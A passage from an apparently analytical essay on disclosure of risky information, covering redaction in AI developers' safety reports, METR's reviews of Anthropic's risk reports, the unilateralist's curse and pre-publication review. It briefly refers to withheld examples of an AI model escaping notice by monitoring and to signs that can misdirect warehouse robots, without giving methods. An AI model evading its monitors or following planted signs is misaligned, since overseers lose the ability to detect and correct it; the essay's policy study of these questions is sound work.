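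Commitments mainly help people hold the author to account. Garrity could spot the overdue flaws because the ledger was public. An author who left a threat out of a framework could use the same method to show, after an attack, when they had learned of it. Omissions would then be traceable, and authors would have less incentive to stay silent to avoid blame, although some may dislike that traceability. Defenders can't use the omitted text until the author reveals it.

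### Redaction in AI developers' safety documents

Laws now require some AI developers to publish safety documents but let them redact parts. California's SB 53 allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the full text for five years. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely and allows redactions on similar grounds.

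Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports, apart from anything in a model report that national security law forbids them to share. They only have to publish summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The summaries can leave out anything that would undermine the companies' protections or reveal sensitive commercial information.

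In California, by contrast, the developer doesn't have to show anyone the removed passages when it publishes. It could accurately describe a redaction as "details of our monitoring, removed for security" without disclosing that the details were unflattering.

Redactions can change how readers judge a company's safeguards. In a case from October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of a report in which Anthropic concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

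Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since an account of how a model escaped notice could help another model or a person do it again. But anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers could correct this in one sentence without revealing any method. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

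Anthropic used its rights more heavily the following month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a competitive reason, although faster progress elsewhere could also be a safety concern.

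Redaction can also hide how unsure an author is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report described AI's effect on the company's research as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The omitted uncertainty would have been of little use to an attacker but important to anyone relying on the threshold.

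METR had negotiated a partial remedy that let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a shorter statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Such a statement places almost no burden on the company, but readers still have to trust the reviewer, who depends on the company for access.

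Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title sent that day, argued that a reason to keep something from the public isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that could read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

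Byrne is right that commercial secrecy can justify a redacted public version but is a weak reason to refuse every confidential reader. A company might still fear a leak, and that fear is more reasonable the more people would see the document.

### The unilateralist's curse

In most of these arrangements, the person who holds the information decides what happens to it, which becomes a problem when several people hold the same information. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and has to decide whether to publish.

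Suppose that publishing a certain method would do more harm than good, and that ten groups have discovered it. Each studies the question carefully but has a 10% chance, *p*, of wrongly deciding to publish. If the *n* groups decide independently, then:

*Chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

With five groups the chance would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 88%. The method can be published without any group being reckless, because the decision falls to whichever group is most optimistic about publishing. For the overall chance to fall to 10%, each of the ten groups would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%.

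Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by discussing the decision or voting on it. If the ten groups voted and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same misleading article, a vote will help much less. A vote can also block information that should be published. Suppose publication would do good, but caution or fear of blame gives each of the ten groups only a 40% chance of recognising this. At least one would almost certainly publish if they acted alone, but the chance of six or more voting in favour is only 17%. Peterson believed this was the situation in industrial control systems, where the entire industry was too comfortable with silence.

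The case for deciding collectively whether to publish is strongest when a mistaken publication would be catastrophic and the groups involved have no shared reason to keep quiet. Manufacturers deciding whether to reveal a flaw in their own robots do have such a reason. A body that also included independent researchers and the robots' owners would be less likely to be biased towards secrecy.

### Review before publication

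Some research communities already ask for a second opinion. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers and that research leaders consider them early in a project. It also asked conferences and journals to consider these harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raised serious concerns.

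At NeurIPS, a large AI conference, ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who comment on it and advise the organisers. But many AI researchers post their papers online before a conference reviews them, so the ethics review may come too late to withhold anything. An employer or funder can intervene earlier, as in RAND's procedure for biology, but it may have its own interest in publishing or hiding the result.

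Before release, a framework's author could ask for a similar review from one person who attacks such systems and another who defends them. The defender's job would be to object to cautious edits that make an entry useless.

### Whether restricted access favours large institutions

Vetting readers tends to favour people who are easy to vet. IBBIS asks about an applicant's affiliation, which a university scientist can supply more easily than an independent researcher. Project Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies, but the businesses that most need help may have no security staff and no contact at an AI developer. Insiders could also use their early knowledge to sell protection to everyone else.

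Organisers can reduce this bias. Anthropic offers maintainers of critical open-source projects free scans of their code, and lets security professionals apply for access suited to defensive work. The universities or nonprofits that Longpre and colleagues wanted to approve outside testers could also vouch for readers of a restricted document. Even with these measures, someone still has to apply and wait for an answer.

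The bias does the most harm when the restricted material includes the warning itself. A small warehouse operator who doesn't know that signs can misdirect the warehouse's robot won't know to ask the manufacturer for a fix or to apply for the restricted details.
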